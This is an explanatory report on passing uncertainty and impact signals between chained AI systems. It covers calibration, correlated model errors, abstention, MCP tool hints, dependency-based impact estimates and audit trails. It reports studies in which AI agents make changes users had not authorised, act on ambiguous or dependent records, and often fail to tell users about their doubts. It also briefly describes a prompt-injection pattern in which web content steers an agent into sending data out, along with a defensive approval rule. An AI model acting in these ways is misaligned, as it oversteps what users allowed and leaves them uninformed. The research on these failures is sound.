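ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Suppose an agent classifies 100 invoices. It assigns 90% confidence to 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It assigns 60% confidence to the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

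A confidence signal can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. An agent that processes 80% of invoices correctly can report 80% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated, but its scores won't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. Calibration also depends on which cases reach the receiver. Suppose two thirds of the invoices are ordinary, and the agent gets 95% of those right but only 50% of the unusual ones. Its constant 80% is correct on average. If another program then handles the ordinary invoices and forwards only the unusual ones, the next system receives answers labelled 80% of which half are wrong, even though neither the agent nor its scores have changed. For a chain of systems, it is therefore not enough to test the first system's calibration on its full workload.

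### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Instead of one answer and a probability, a system can return a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. Conformal prediction is a method for building such sets around almost any model, including a badly calibrated one. It starts from n past cases with known answers. For each, the software calculates a score that is high when the model found the true answer unlikely, such as one minus the probability that the model gave it. To miss at most a share α of new cases, it sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as its cutoff q. (The brackets mean rounding up.) For a new case x, it returns every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff:

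C(x) = {y : score(x, y) ≤ q}, with P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 past cases and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every answer to which the model gives at least 15%. Suppose a customer-service model gives 55% to a refund, 30% to a replacement, 10% to a refusal and 5% to passing the case on. The set is {refund, replacement}. A receiver can use the set without handling probabilities, by acting when it has one member and requesting more information when it has several.

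The guarantee assumes that the new case and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that they could have come in any order with equal probability, so new cases roughly have to resemble old ones. It also holds only on average, so a method that covers 90% of all cases may cover 99% of the easy ones and far fewer of the hard ones. Both conditions cause trouble in a cascade, because a system that receives other systems' errors is no longer getting the kind of input it got before. The prices of the book about flies in April 2011, for example, did not resemble any past prices. In a feedback loop, the system's own output helps make the new cases unusual, so the guarantee is likely to fail when it would be most useful. A sudden increase in set size may still be a helpful warning, but the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

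### Five stages at 90%

An uncertainty signal can matter more in a chain than in a single system. If five stages are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and no stage corrects an earlier one, the whole chain is right only

0.9⁵ = 0.59,

or 59% of the time. A user who sees only the last stage's "90%" will be badly misled.

Independence is a strong assumption. If five stages are each right 90% of the time, the whole chain is right between 50% of the time, if no two stages fail on the same case, and 90% of the time, if they all fail on the same cases. Each stage can add its own failure probability to the total it receives and pass on 10%, 20% and so on up to 50%. This total never understates the chance of failure, however the errors are related, but it is often too high. Multiplying the reliabilities instead gives 90%, 81%, 73%, 66% and 59%, which is more accurate if the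 errors are independent.

Suppose each stage flags half of its errors, and a checker corrects whatever is flagged. Each stage is then right 95% of the time, and the whole chain is right 77% of the time. If the stages also flag 5% of their correct outputs by mistake, the checker examines about 48 outputs for every 100 tasks, and 18 more of those tasks are done correctly than without the checks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a wrong result can do.

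### What happens to a score on the way

*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happens to uncertainty signals after a system produces them. It sorts the research by where the signal is used: within one request to a model (P1), elsewhere in the technical system (P2), or outside it, among people and organisations (P3). These three levels divide into nine classes.

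| Class | What happens to the signal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P1.1 | It changes as the model works | Uncertainty jumps at the few words where the rest of the answer could go several ways |
| P1.2 | It takes a new form | The model samples several answers and turns their disagreement into one score |
| P1.3 | It steers the computation | The model stops a line of reasoning that has low confidence |
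| P2.1 | It travels from step to step | The system weights several lines of reasoning by confidence when it merges them |
| P2.2 | It decides the next step | A small model on a phone hands a hard question to a large remote one |
| P2.3 | It crosses an interface | Agents in a debate attach a confidence to each message |
| P2.4 | It changes later runs | Developers drop unreliable feedback from the training data |
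| P3.1 | People respond to it | Hedged wording prompts a user to check an answer |
| P3.2 | Organisations use it as evidence | An evaluation report gives a margin of error that limits what the company may claim |

Their running example is an office assistant that answers questions about purchasing rules. An employee asks whether she can approve a contractor's laptop under the travel budget. The assistant finds passages about employees but little about contractors. A coverage score records this gap, and the system uses the score to decide whether to search again. If the gap remains, the system warns the employee that a person should review the case. A record of many similar warnings could give managers evidence that the assistant handles contractors poorly.

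Xia and colleagues argue that signals in such a chain often fail because their meaning changes, even when the numbers were right. A score of 0.9 from a checking program may mean that the draft agrees with the passages found. The next component can easily treat it as a 90% chance that the employee is allowed to buy the laptop, although the passages don't cover contractors at all. People can also use a score for a more consequential decision than it supports. For instance, a developer may introduce the coverage score to rank searches, and a colleague may later use it to decide whether purchases go through.

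They recommend sending a signal's meaning along with it. They would track what the signal is about, what it is for, where it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who acts on it. The five ADS-B fields do some of this by definition, because nobody who follows the rule can mistake a NACv for a statement about position. But richer signals fit fewer interfaces. Almost any program can accept a single number, but a system that has the set {refund, replacement} must discard most of that information if the next program accepts only a number between 0 and 1. Aviation needed a good deal of committee work to standardize its fields, and AI agents from different companies have no equivalent fields.

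*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes one such interface. A separate evaluator examines each action that an AI system proposes. It returns a safety score, its uncertainty about that score, and a second uncertainty that is high when earlier audits have rarely covered similar cases. It also returns the threshold for each uncertainty and the evaluator's version. If either uncertainty reaches its threshold, the system doesn't act and sends the case for review. In the paper's hospital example, a patient reports a possible side effect and an assistant drafts advice on whether to keep taking the drug. The system holds the draft back because auditors have checked too little advice of this sort, even if the evaluator is confident in its score. This is a sensible defence against confident errors, since the second uncertainty doesn't come from the model whose confidence is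 in doubt. Malomgré and Simoens have shown in two demonstrations that the design runs, but they say they can't yet offer evidence for all its intended uses.

If developers discard the most doubtful tenth of an agent's training examples before each new version, 35% of the original examples remain after ten versions, and the unusual cases have probably gone first. Each version may look well calibrated when tested, even as the range of cases it can handle shrinks. Xia and colleagues warn that tests within one run or on a fixed set of questions cannot detect such loops, and they call for tests that follow a system over many runs.

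There is less evidence on whether passing uncertainty on improves the final result. Xia and colleagues cite work in which hedged wording led people to rely less on doubtful answers and do their task more accurately. They also describe many designs in which programs receive the signals, but they find that researchers test scores far more often at the system that produces them than at the one that receives them. They call for experiments that hold the source of uncertainty fixed and vary what the receiving system does with it. There is also no general theory of when calibrated scores stay calibrated after several components have combined them, so good calibration on single questions is weak grounds for trusting an agent's confidence at the end of a twenty-step task.

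### Counting the same evidence twice

Combining scores can go wrong even when every score is calibrated. Suppose a payment is as likely to be fraudulent as not, and two agents each report an 80% probability of fraud. A report of 80% multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the agents worked from independent evidence, the odds become

1 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1,

which is a probability of 94%. If both agents merely repeated the same entry in the same database, the second report adds nothing, and the probability is still 80%. A receiver that multiplies anyway will claim 94% and be right 80% of the time.

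The error grows when reports travel in a circle. If the first agent treats the second's report as fresh evidence, the odds rise to 64 to 1. Each report multiplies the odds by 4 (the loop gain), so after five multiplications they reach 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%, even though all the evidence comes from one database entry. As the agents' confidence rises, a monitor that trips on low confidence becomes less likely to stop them.

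Engineers who combine readings from several sensors have a rule for this, called covariance intersection. Let a and b be two estimates of the same quantity, such as an aircraft's position, with covariance matrices A and B, which describe how uncertain each estimate is in each direction. If the errors are independent, the combined covariance P satisfies P⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + B⁻¹. When nobody knows how the errors are related, covariance intersection uses

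P⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹ and c = P(ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b),

where c is the combined estimate and ω is a weight between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses to make P small. Because the weights add up to 1, the rule never counts more than one full portion of evidence. The result does not overstate its precision under any correlation, as long as neither input overstates its own.

For example, one sensor may locate an aircraft to within 10 metres east to west but only 100 metres north to south, and a second sensor may do the reverse. With equal weights, the rule gives an uncertainty of about 14 metres in both directions. Treating the sensors' errors as independent would give about 10 metres, but they may not be independent. If the second sensor has the same uncertainty as the first in every direction, combining them with this rule adds no precision.

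A similar rule for probabilities averages the logarithms of the odds instead of adding them, so two reports of 80% stay at 80%. This protects the receiver from false certainty, but it also gives 80% when the two agents worked independently and the result should be 94%. Where possible, it is better for each report to list its sources, so that the receiver can count a shared source once. However, two language models can share a source that no list would mention, because they learned from much the same text.

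### Language models that make the same mistakes

Several studies have measured how often language models fail together. One of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, a public set of tests, two related models from Meta did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the models a developer would most like to use as a second opinion may be the least independent.

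Some agreement is due to chance. On a question with four options, two models that pick at random among the three wrong ones will agree a third of the time. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compares actual agreement with chance on the 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had guessed among these, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer on a typical question. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%, and on some questions all 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

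In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions. At least one model in the test had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote doesn't reveal which one.

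The statistics of averages explain why extra models help so little. If n equally precise estimates have a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, fifteen estimates are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of further estimates can raise this above 2.

This pattern predates chatbots. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine commercial systems for text, images and speech, with 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. On every task, the systems all succeeded or all failed on the same case more often than their separate error rates would predict. When one system improved, it mainly helped people the others already served well. Because the systems' errors overlap this much, a receiver should treat agreement among similar models as roughly one report.

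### Declining to decide

The simplest uncertainty signal is abstention, or refusing to decide. It needs no interpretation, and a receiving system can't mistake it for permission. Developers usually add abstention after training, by having a system abstain whenever its confidence is below a threshold. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, instead trained a small language model to answer YES, NO or TBD ("to be decided"). For example, if the model is told that a manager approved one new project and asked whether she approved all of them, the right answer is TBD.

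The model was trained on about 419,000 examples and answered 82.6% of 44,597 new ones correctly. Chandrasekaran also reports the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model gives an answer too often or too rarely. Averaged over the three answers (YES, NO and TBD), it was 0.825, against 0.495 when the same model had to choose between YES and NO. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of abstaining, because a model that can't answer TBD scores zero on that answer and so can't average more than 0.67. When the system also used an ordinary confidence threshold to set aside the least confident 10% of cases, the score on the rest rose to 0.863.

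The most worrying errors are those in which the model made a decision when it should have abstained. It did so in about one in five of the 14,064 cases that called for abstention, answering YES in 1,729 and NO in 1,143. Its average confidence in the wrong YES answers was 74%, and a 60% confidence threshold would have let at least a third of them through. Learned abstention reduces confident errors, but those that remain are no easier to detect than before.

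Chandrasekaran, who works at a company and is the paper's only author, acknowledges the study's limits. The examples come mostly from public datasets that test whether one sentence follows from another, and he makes no claim that the results carry over to real approvals or payments. The model reads only about a hundred words at a time. He did not compare it with separately trained models that abstain, or with conformal prediction. The calibration error also depends on the method. On the same validation data, it was 0.034 with one way of sorting answers into bins and 0.041 in another analysis. The study tests only a single decision, so it doesn't show whether abstention would improve the result of a longer chain.

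Each abstention gives a person a case to review. The model answered TBD in 31.5% of cases, and about a fifth of those had a definite answer. The 31.5% reflects the mix of cases in the test, but at that rate a business making 10,000 decisions a day would send about 3,150 to people. At five minutes each, they would occupy 33 full-time reviewers, nearly seven of them on cases the model should have decided. Reviewers, like servers, can be overloaded. If they can handle 3,500 cases a day and an upstream fault doubles the number of doubtful ones, the backlog grows by 2,800 cases a day, just when quick answers matter most.

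People under that pressure may approve whatever appears on the screen. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists approval fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, as the characteristic weaknesses of designs in which a person reviews an agent's work. Microsoft's design advice adds that the hand-off may come too late, or that the user may not notice it or know how to take over. A warning can also reach people who have no reason to act on it, as the 97 e-mails at Knight Capital did. ADS-B avoids many of these problems because receiving software can apply a threshold to the NIC without waiting for a person to read it.

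Automatic fallbacks can reduce the number of cases that people have to review. Microsoft suggests handing a doubtful case to an older or simpler system where one exists, and the customer-service model could ask the customer whether she would prefer a refund or a replacement. Reviewers should see only the cases where a mistake would be expensive. A threshold on confidence alone can't identify these, because it treats an order for printer paper the same as 5,000 refunds if the agent is 74% sure of both.

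## How can a system signal how much its action could affect?

An agent that is 74% sure has a 26% chance of being wrong, whatever it is about to do. If the order for printer paper is wrong, the shop loses perhaps $60, so the expected loss is about $16. If each of the 5,000 refunds is worth $10, a mistake costs up to $50,000, and the expected loss is $13,000. Suppose a person's time to check either action costs $40. Checking the paper order would then waste money, but letting the refunds through unchecked would be reckless. The general rule is to review an action when

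p × L > c,

where p is the probability of error, L is the loss that an error would cause, and c is the cost of the review. With a possible loss of $50,000 and a review cost of $40, review pays whenever p is above 40/50,000, or 0.08%.

The threshold is so low that the agent's confidence hardly matters. At 99.9% confidence the expected loss is still $50, so review is still worthwhile. Even if the agent's stated confidence is above 99.92%, the operator needs evidence that it is calibrated. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 0.08%, the operator would need to see about 3,740 such decisions in a row without a mistake, and few agents issue that many mass refunds. For large actions, estimating L is therefore more useful than improving the estimate of p.

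The rule assumes that the reviewer catches every error. One who catches only half of them doubles the threshold, to 0.16%. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, add the option of taking a precaution without checking first, such as updating a program that a change might break. If the precaution costs a, a check pays when

c + p × a < min(a, p × L).

If the precaution costs $500 and the other figures stay the same, the check is worth its cost when p is between about 0.08% and 92%. Above 92%, taking the precaution immediately is cheaper.

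### Reach, speed and reversibility

An impact signal has to cover how many systems an action reaches, how fast its effects spread and whether anyone can undo them, because the same mistake can cause very different losses. A faulty setting that costs $50 on one server costs $50,000 on a thousand. A fault that costs $50 a minute costs $500 if someone stops it after ten minutes, but $180,000 if it runs for 60 hours over a weekend. If the shop can recover 90% of the refunds, the loss falls to $5,000 and the review threshold rises to 0.8%.

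In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of reversibility for agents' actions. R0 is for actions that change nothing. An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A deleted public message fails the last condition because people may remember it. R2 allows a limited difference from the earlier state that the user accepts. R4 includes any message meant for outsiders and any action that the software doesn't recognise.

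An action can also stop being reversible over time. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original but erased whatever someone else had written since. A "reversible" label should therefore come with a time limit.

Actions are hard to classify. In a review of a sample of Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels, Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. Some of the disagreements were about whether an outsider might see the change or who could undo it. *POLAR* (2026) takes a different approach. According to Waghmare and Sufi, it searches for steps that would reverse an action and rejects the action if it isn't reversible enough.

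### The Model Context Protocol's hints

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI agents to tools, such as a program that searches e-mail or deletes files. The server that offers a tool can attach four hints to it. The table gives the wording of each hint from *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page of MCP's official developer documentation, and the value that the client (the program using the tool) should assume if the hint is missing.

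| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | "the tool only performs read operations without changing state" | false |
| destructiveHint | "the tool can perform destructive updates to its environment" | true |
| idempotentHint | repeating a call with the same arguments "has no additional effect" | false |
| openWorldHint | the tool can interact with an unpredictable or changing set of outside entities, as in a web search | true |

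A client might skip the confirmation for a read-only tool, warn the user before a destructive one runs, retry an idempotent one after a failure, and check an open-world tool's output for malicious instructions. The defaults for missing hints describe the riskiest case, but many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026).

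A server can claim a tool is read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), therefore requires clients to treat such hints as "untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The danger comes from hints that make a client less careful. A client can still safely believe an unknown server that calls its own tool destructive, because the worst result is an unnecessary warning.

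Even truthful hints leave out most of L. A tool that deletes files has the same hint whether the file is a temporary copy or a company's only set of accounts. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints of 481 tools into their classes, and for 118 tools the result differed from their own label. For 20 tools, the hints would have let an action through where the label required approval, and for 41 the hints would have required approval where the label let the action through. Their labels are drafts, so the comparison doesn't show whether the hints or the labels were wrong. But the hints cannot express a partial remedy, such as a refund that arrives a week late.

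A tool's risk also depends on which other tools the agent can use. Searching e-mail is fairly harmless by itself, but it becomes dangerous if the agent also reads web pages that may contain an attacker's instructions and can send messages to outsiders. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once the agent has read data, requires approval for any action that could send data out. They applied it to recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have stopped that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a rule that distinguished only reading from writing. In 1,209 harmless runs, their rule would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more times than the read-write rule. No one answered the approval requests, so the test doesn't show how many people would have approved the attacks. The maintainers' working group is considering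 whether some hints should depend on what is happening when the agent calls the tool.

### Labels that travel with a request

Google gives each request inside its systems one of four labels. CRITICAL_PLUS is for requests whose failure would seriously affect users, and CRITICAL is the default for live services. SHEDDABLE_PLUS is the default for batch jobs, which can try again minutes or hours later. SHEDDABLE is for work that can often fail without much harm. An overloaded server rejects requests with lower labels first. Suppose it can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,300, of which 800 have one of the two critical labels, 300 are SHEDDABLE_PLUS and 200 are SHEDDABLE. It can reject all 200 SHEDDABLE requests and 100 of the SHEDDABLE_PLUS requests, and still answer every critical one. If it rejected requests at random, it would reject about 185 critical ones every second.

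The label matters most several services away from the user. When a service handles a request by sending requests to other services, the new requests carry the original label by default. The label therefore indicates to a database that a customer is waiting for the answer, even if the database has no information about the programs in between. Google sets the label as close to the user's browser or phone as possible. Before Google had a common standard, many of its systems used their own labels, which were often incompatible.

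Google's labels describe how much harm follows if a request fails, not how urgent the request is. Search suggestions that appear while someone is typing must arrive quickly or not at all, but Google considers them highly sheddable because nobody suffers much if they don't arrive. The review rule depends instead on how much harm a wrong request could do if it succeeds. A mass refund could reasonably be SHEDDABLE in Google's sense, because it can wait until tomorrow, and still need a review before it runs, so an agent's actions need a second label for the harm they could do.

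### Adding up the dependents

A dependency graph records which systems rely on which others. With such a graph, software can estimate an action's impact by adding up, over every system the action could reach, the probability of disruption times the loss:

impact = Σ_v P(v is disrupted) × L_v.

Futurism reports on incidents that network engineer Sayali Patil described in VentureBeat. AI agents that repair slow connections restarted a server while three other services were handling a rush of traffic, and the restart did more damage than the slowness had. In an invented example, restarting the server costs $20 in lost work on the server itself, and three services depend on it.

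| Dependent service | Probability of disruption | Loss if disrupted | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 30% | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Search | 50% | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Stock reports | 90% | $100 | $90 |

Restarting the server now has an expected cost of $7,110, of which only the $20 local cost is visible to the agent. If the slow server costs the company $200 an hour, waiting 12 hours for a quiet time of night costs $2,400. At night a checkout failure might cost only $500 and a search failure $100, which reduces the expected cost of the restart to $310. Waiting would then cost $2,710 in total, much less than restarting now, but an agent given only the local cost would restart the server at once.

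The sum must also include systems that depend on the action indirectly. If checkout has a 30% chance of failing, and its failure stops the warehouse half the time, the warehouse has a 15% chance of disruption, and a loss of $10,000 there adds $1,500. If the disruption can reach a system by two routes, the sum should count that system once, using the probability that at least one route disrupts it. The expected total is correct even if the services tend to fail together, but the worst case is then much more likely than if they failed independently.

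The difficult part is estimating the probabilities. Su and colleagues tested how well software can predict which components a change to a program will break. Their simplest method, which marked every component that the graph connected to the change, had an F1 score of 0.431 on simulated systems. A language model trained on the results of actual changes scored 0.571. The graph was better for the dependencies it contained, but the model found some breakages caused by connections missing from the graph. A score of 0.571 still means many missed or false warnings, so these estimates are more useful for ranking actions than for calculating the dollar cost of one. The agent's own tests can't replace these estimates, because they can all pass while a program elsewhere stops working.

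### Do AI agents foresee their side effects?

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in a realistic copy of a company's IT system with 55 automatic workflows that the agents could not see. One workflow lowers an employee's security clearance when she has more than three pieces of equipment. Another takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance than she has. An agent that assigns her a new laptop can therefore cause her to lose an older one, even though each of its commands reports success. Leading models consistently failed to predict such effects. Agents completed up to seven times as many tasks when they could see every change in the database after each action. This suggests that missing information was a large part of the problem, though few companies will give an agent such a complete view. The study dates from February 2026, and newer models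 may do better.

Other experiments measured what agents do rather than what they predict. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models handled ordinary requests involving e-mail, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of all runs, and 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the model made at least one change that the user hadn't authorised. The rate was about 22% where records depended on one another, as in a series of meetings, and 9% where they didn't. Much of the total came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. With the other requests, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. An unauthorised change may be harmless, so these figures don't measure damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for a completed task that also causes unintended damage.

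*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that a signal can help. It tested agents that were asked to cancel Sophia Silva's flight when there were two reservations in that name. When the search returned only one reservation, the newest Claude and GPT models cancelled it in at least 93% of runs, but in fewer than 15% if the result included a note that others might match. Earlier models cancelled in 79% of runs with or without the note, and most of them stopped only when the search listed both reservations.

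Zhao and colleagues also tested a signal closer to the dependency count. Users asked agents to deactivate an account, and the record showed that its owner was still assigned to a project. In tasks of this kind, 27 earlier models acted in 67% of runs. When the user had claimed that there was no such assignment, the models acted in only 28%. A count of dependents apparently deters agents more when it contradicts something they have been told, so the number alone may not be enough to stop them. When told that an action was reversible, agents that had held back acted more often, and most didn't reliably tell the user about their doubt, so the user had no reason to undo the action.

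### Why a sender might understate its impact

A sender with perfect information might still choose the wrong label. Suppose a shop that uses an agent pays the full $40 for a review but bears only $1,000 of a possible $50,000 loss, while its suppliers bear the rest. For the shop, a review is worth paying for only if the probability of error is above 4%, which is 50 times the threshold that would be best for everyone. The shop could choose a low label honestly, because it may never have learned what its suppliers lose.

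Splitting an action into smaller ones has the same effect as understating its impact. A $10 refund never justifies a $40 review, even if the refund is certainly wrong, so 5,000 refunds could pass one at a time. The receiver has to add up related actions over a period instead of judging each by its own label. A payment company sees every refund, so it can do this without trusting the shop.

Teams using Google's labels have the opposite incentive, to mark everything critical. Google's systems can limit each customer's use of each label separately, so a team that overuses CRITICAL runs out of its own allowance. Similarly, a system with impact labels could limit how much "low-impact" activity a sender may carry out before a person reviews it.

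### Half a million harmless chargers

Even a truthful sender that knows what depends on it can't see what others are about to do. That is how the electricity companies in Chiodo and Müller's hypothetical case all chose the same hour. A home car charger might draw 7 kilowatts, which is negligible for a national grid. If 500,000 of them start at two in the morning, they draw 3.5 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. If the grid has 3 gigawatts to spare, it can supply about 428,000 chargers, and the rest overload it.

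Impact signals should include physical quantities, such as kilowatts or requests per second, as well as the sender's estimate of the harm. Each of 500,000 chargers could accurately report that its own expected damage is close to zero, and the sum of those reports would still be close to zero. A report of "7 kilowatts from 2:00 AM" is more useful because a grid operator can add it to the others to get the total load.

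Chiodo and Müller compare the problem to TV pickup, the jump in British electricity demand when a popular programme ends and viewers switch on their kettles. Suppliers can prepare by reading the broadcast schedule, but the chargers have no such schedule. If companies told the grid operator their plans in advance, it could assign them different starting times. If they shared no information, each charger could still wait a random time of up to an hour, and demand would rise by about 58 megawatts a minute instead of 3.5 gigawatts at once. This gives suppliers time to respond, but it doesn't reduce the final load if the cars are still charging when the last one starts. To keep the total below 3 gigawatts, some cars must wait until others have finished, and arranging that requires someone who can see all the plans.

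## What must be recorded so that a cascade can be traced?

If 500,000 chargers start at once and the grid fails, each electricity company's log can be correct in every entry and still not explain the blackout, because it doesn't show that the other companies chose the same hour.

*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes connecting such records through decision provenance, which can be drawn as a graph with three kinds of node: pieces of data, the processes that used or produced them, and the people or organisations in charge of those processes. The paper suggests building on PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard whose terms for these are entities, activities and agents. (An "agent" here is anyone responsible, not necessarily an AI agent.) An investigator can follow the graph's arrows backwards from a harmful action to its causes, or forwards from a faulty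 input to every other decision that now needs correcting.

Most programs already keep logs, but these are meant for the people who run them. When an output goes to another company, the receiver usually files it under a new number in its own format, and nobody records that the two numbers refer to the same output. Companies also have mixed motives for closing this gap because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a good record may establish that a company is liable for damage or that it is not.

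Programmers can write code that records chosen facts, which keeps the record short but misses whatever they didn't think to include. The operating system or cloud platform can instead record every flow of data between programs. This misses less but produces enormous records, and it can't capture why an employee overrode a warning. Singh and colleagues expect that most systems will need both methods.

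### A broken thermometer

To help trace a cascade, a record must include at least an identifier for the event that started the chain, the input and its source, the version of the system, any meta-signals it received, its decision, the resulting action and the time. For example, a warehouse that stores milk for a shop might have a thermometer stuck at 14 °C. The warehouse's software gives the faulty reading the identifier 7F3A, which appears in all four records below.

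| Record | System and version | Input and its source | Meta-signal received | Decision and action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Warehouse sensor program 3.1 | 14 °C, from thermometer 7 | "calibration overdue" | Accepts the reading and passes it on with the warning | 02:00:00 |
| B | Warehouse stock program 12.0 | 14 °C, from record A | "calibration overdue" | Marks 2,000 crates as spoiled and alerts the shop | 02:00:05 |
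| C | Shop's purchasing agent 5.2 | Spoilage alert, from record B | none | Orders 2,000 crates from a dairy | 02:01:00 |
| D | Dairy's pricing program 8.4 | Order, from record C | none | Raises the price of milk by 20% for all customers | 02:01:30 |

In the morning a café complains about the price. The dairy finds record D and follows it back to the shop's order, then to the spoilage alert and finally to thermometer 7. The trail also shows a second fault that replacing the thermometer would not fix. The stock program received the calibration warning but did not pass it on, so the purchasing agent placed the order without it. With ordinary logs, the dairy would know only that the shop had placed a large order, and the shop would have to search its alerts for one that arrived at about the right time.

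Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, asks for more detail. His records have six groups of fields: the context of the decision, its logic, its thresholds, indicators of its quality, any human override, and its timing, with protection against tampering. Thresholds must be recorded because the same score can lead to different actions under different thresholds. In his example, a payment gets a fraud score of 0.72 and passes because the threshold for review is 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator has to ask whether the score was too low or the threshold too high. The model and the threshold rule often belong to different departments, which log them in different formats and keep the logs for different lengths of time. Storing everything would be expensive, so Solozobov allows shorter records for some decisions.

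### Identifiers that travel with a request

The W3C standard Trace Context specifies how programs pass an identifier such as 7F3A from one to the next. Each web request carries a line with a 32-digit identifier for the whole chain and a 16-digit identifier for the step that sent the request. The receiving program keeps the long identifier and replaces the short one with its own before it calls another program. OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of open-source tools, produces and collects records of this kind. Its conventions for AI agents set common names for items such as the agent, the model and the tool it calls, so that one company's software can read another's records.

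The scheme fits a request that passes from one program to another, but an automated decision often has several inputs. If the purchasing agent combines 40 spoilage alerts into one order, the order's line can list only one preceding step. OpenTelemetry lets developers add links to the other alerts, but they have to remember to do it.

Companies also discard most traces to save storage. If four companies each keep a random 10%, a complete record survives for only one chain in 10,000. Trace Context includes a marker that shows whether the sender kept its part, so the others can keep the same 10%. But the first company usually decides what to keep before anyone knows whether the chain will cause trouble.

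All of this depends on cooperation. A company may remove the identifier to keep outsiders from learning how its systems connect, and an intruder has no reason to send one. A program that copies a price from a public web page receives no identifier.

Investigators also need to know the order of events. If every clock is within ε of the true time, then the time stamps t₁ and t₂ of two events settle which came first only when

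|t₁ − t₂| > 2ε.

With clocks accurate to 50 milliseconds, two events recorded less than a tenth of a second apart could have happened in either order. Knight Capital's router made about 150 trades in a tenth of a second. More accurate clocks help, and so do links between records. If record C lists record B as its input, B came first, regardless of their timestamps.

### What a hash chain can prove

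A company that fears blame may be tempted to edit its log. A hash function turns any text into a short digest, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry's digest also covers the digest before it:

dₙ = H(entryₙ, dₙ₋₁).

If a warehouse employee later deletes "calibration overdue" from record A, the digest of A changes, and so does every digest after it. The employee could recalculate them all within seconds, so the warehouse must regularly give its latest digest to an outsider, such as the shop or a regulator. If it does this every hour, nobody can secretly change an entry more than an hour old.

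A hash chain can't prove that an entry was true when the program wrote it, and would preserve the false reading of 14 °C unchanged. It also can't prove that the log is complete, because an event that was never logged leaves no gap in the chain. Recording each handover on both sides helps reveal omissions. If the stock program had not logged the calibration warning, record A would still show that the sensor program had sent it. This fails if both sides leave out the same thing, which is quite likely when one company runs both programs.

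Deleting a customer's personal details from an entry breaks the chain just as tampering does. To avoid this, a company can keep the details elsewhere and put only a digest in the chain, computed from the details and a secret random number so that nobody can guess the details from it. The company can then delete the details and the number without breaking the chain.

### A complete record of a wrong decision

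An archive can be complete and tamper-proof and still not reveal an error. Solozobov describes how this might happen in fraud detection. A delay leaves a customer's recent payments out of the data, but the data arrives in the expected format and passes every check. A payment that should have scored 0.85 scores 0.62 and goes through. No one reviews it, so there is no case file, and its record looks the same as that of a legitimate payment. If the faulty data has the same overall statistics as correct data, monitoring doesn't detect the fault, and losses grow until a complaint or an audit reveals them.

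Errors in the other direction, such as wrongly blocked payments, are easier to find because the customer usually complains. Solozobov notes that complaints don't reveal errors where people have no practical way to appeal, as when software suspends someone's welfare payments. Finding the affected decisions afterwards requires both the true outcomes and an independent record of what the data should have been. An audit trail should therefore identify the original source of each input, so that someone can check the input against it.

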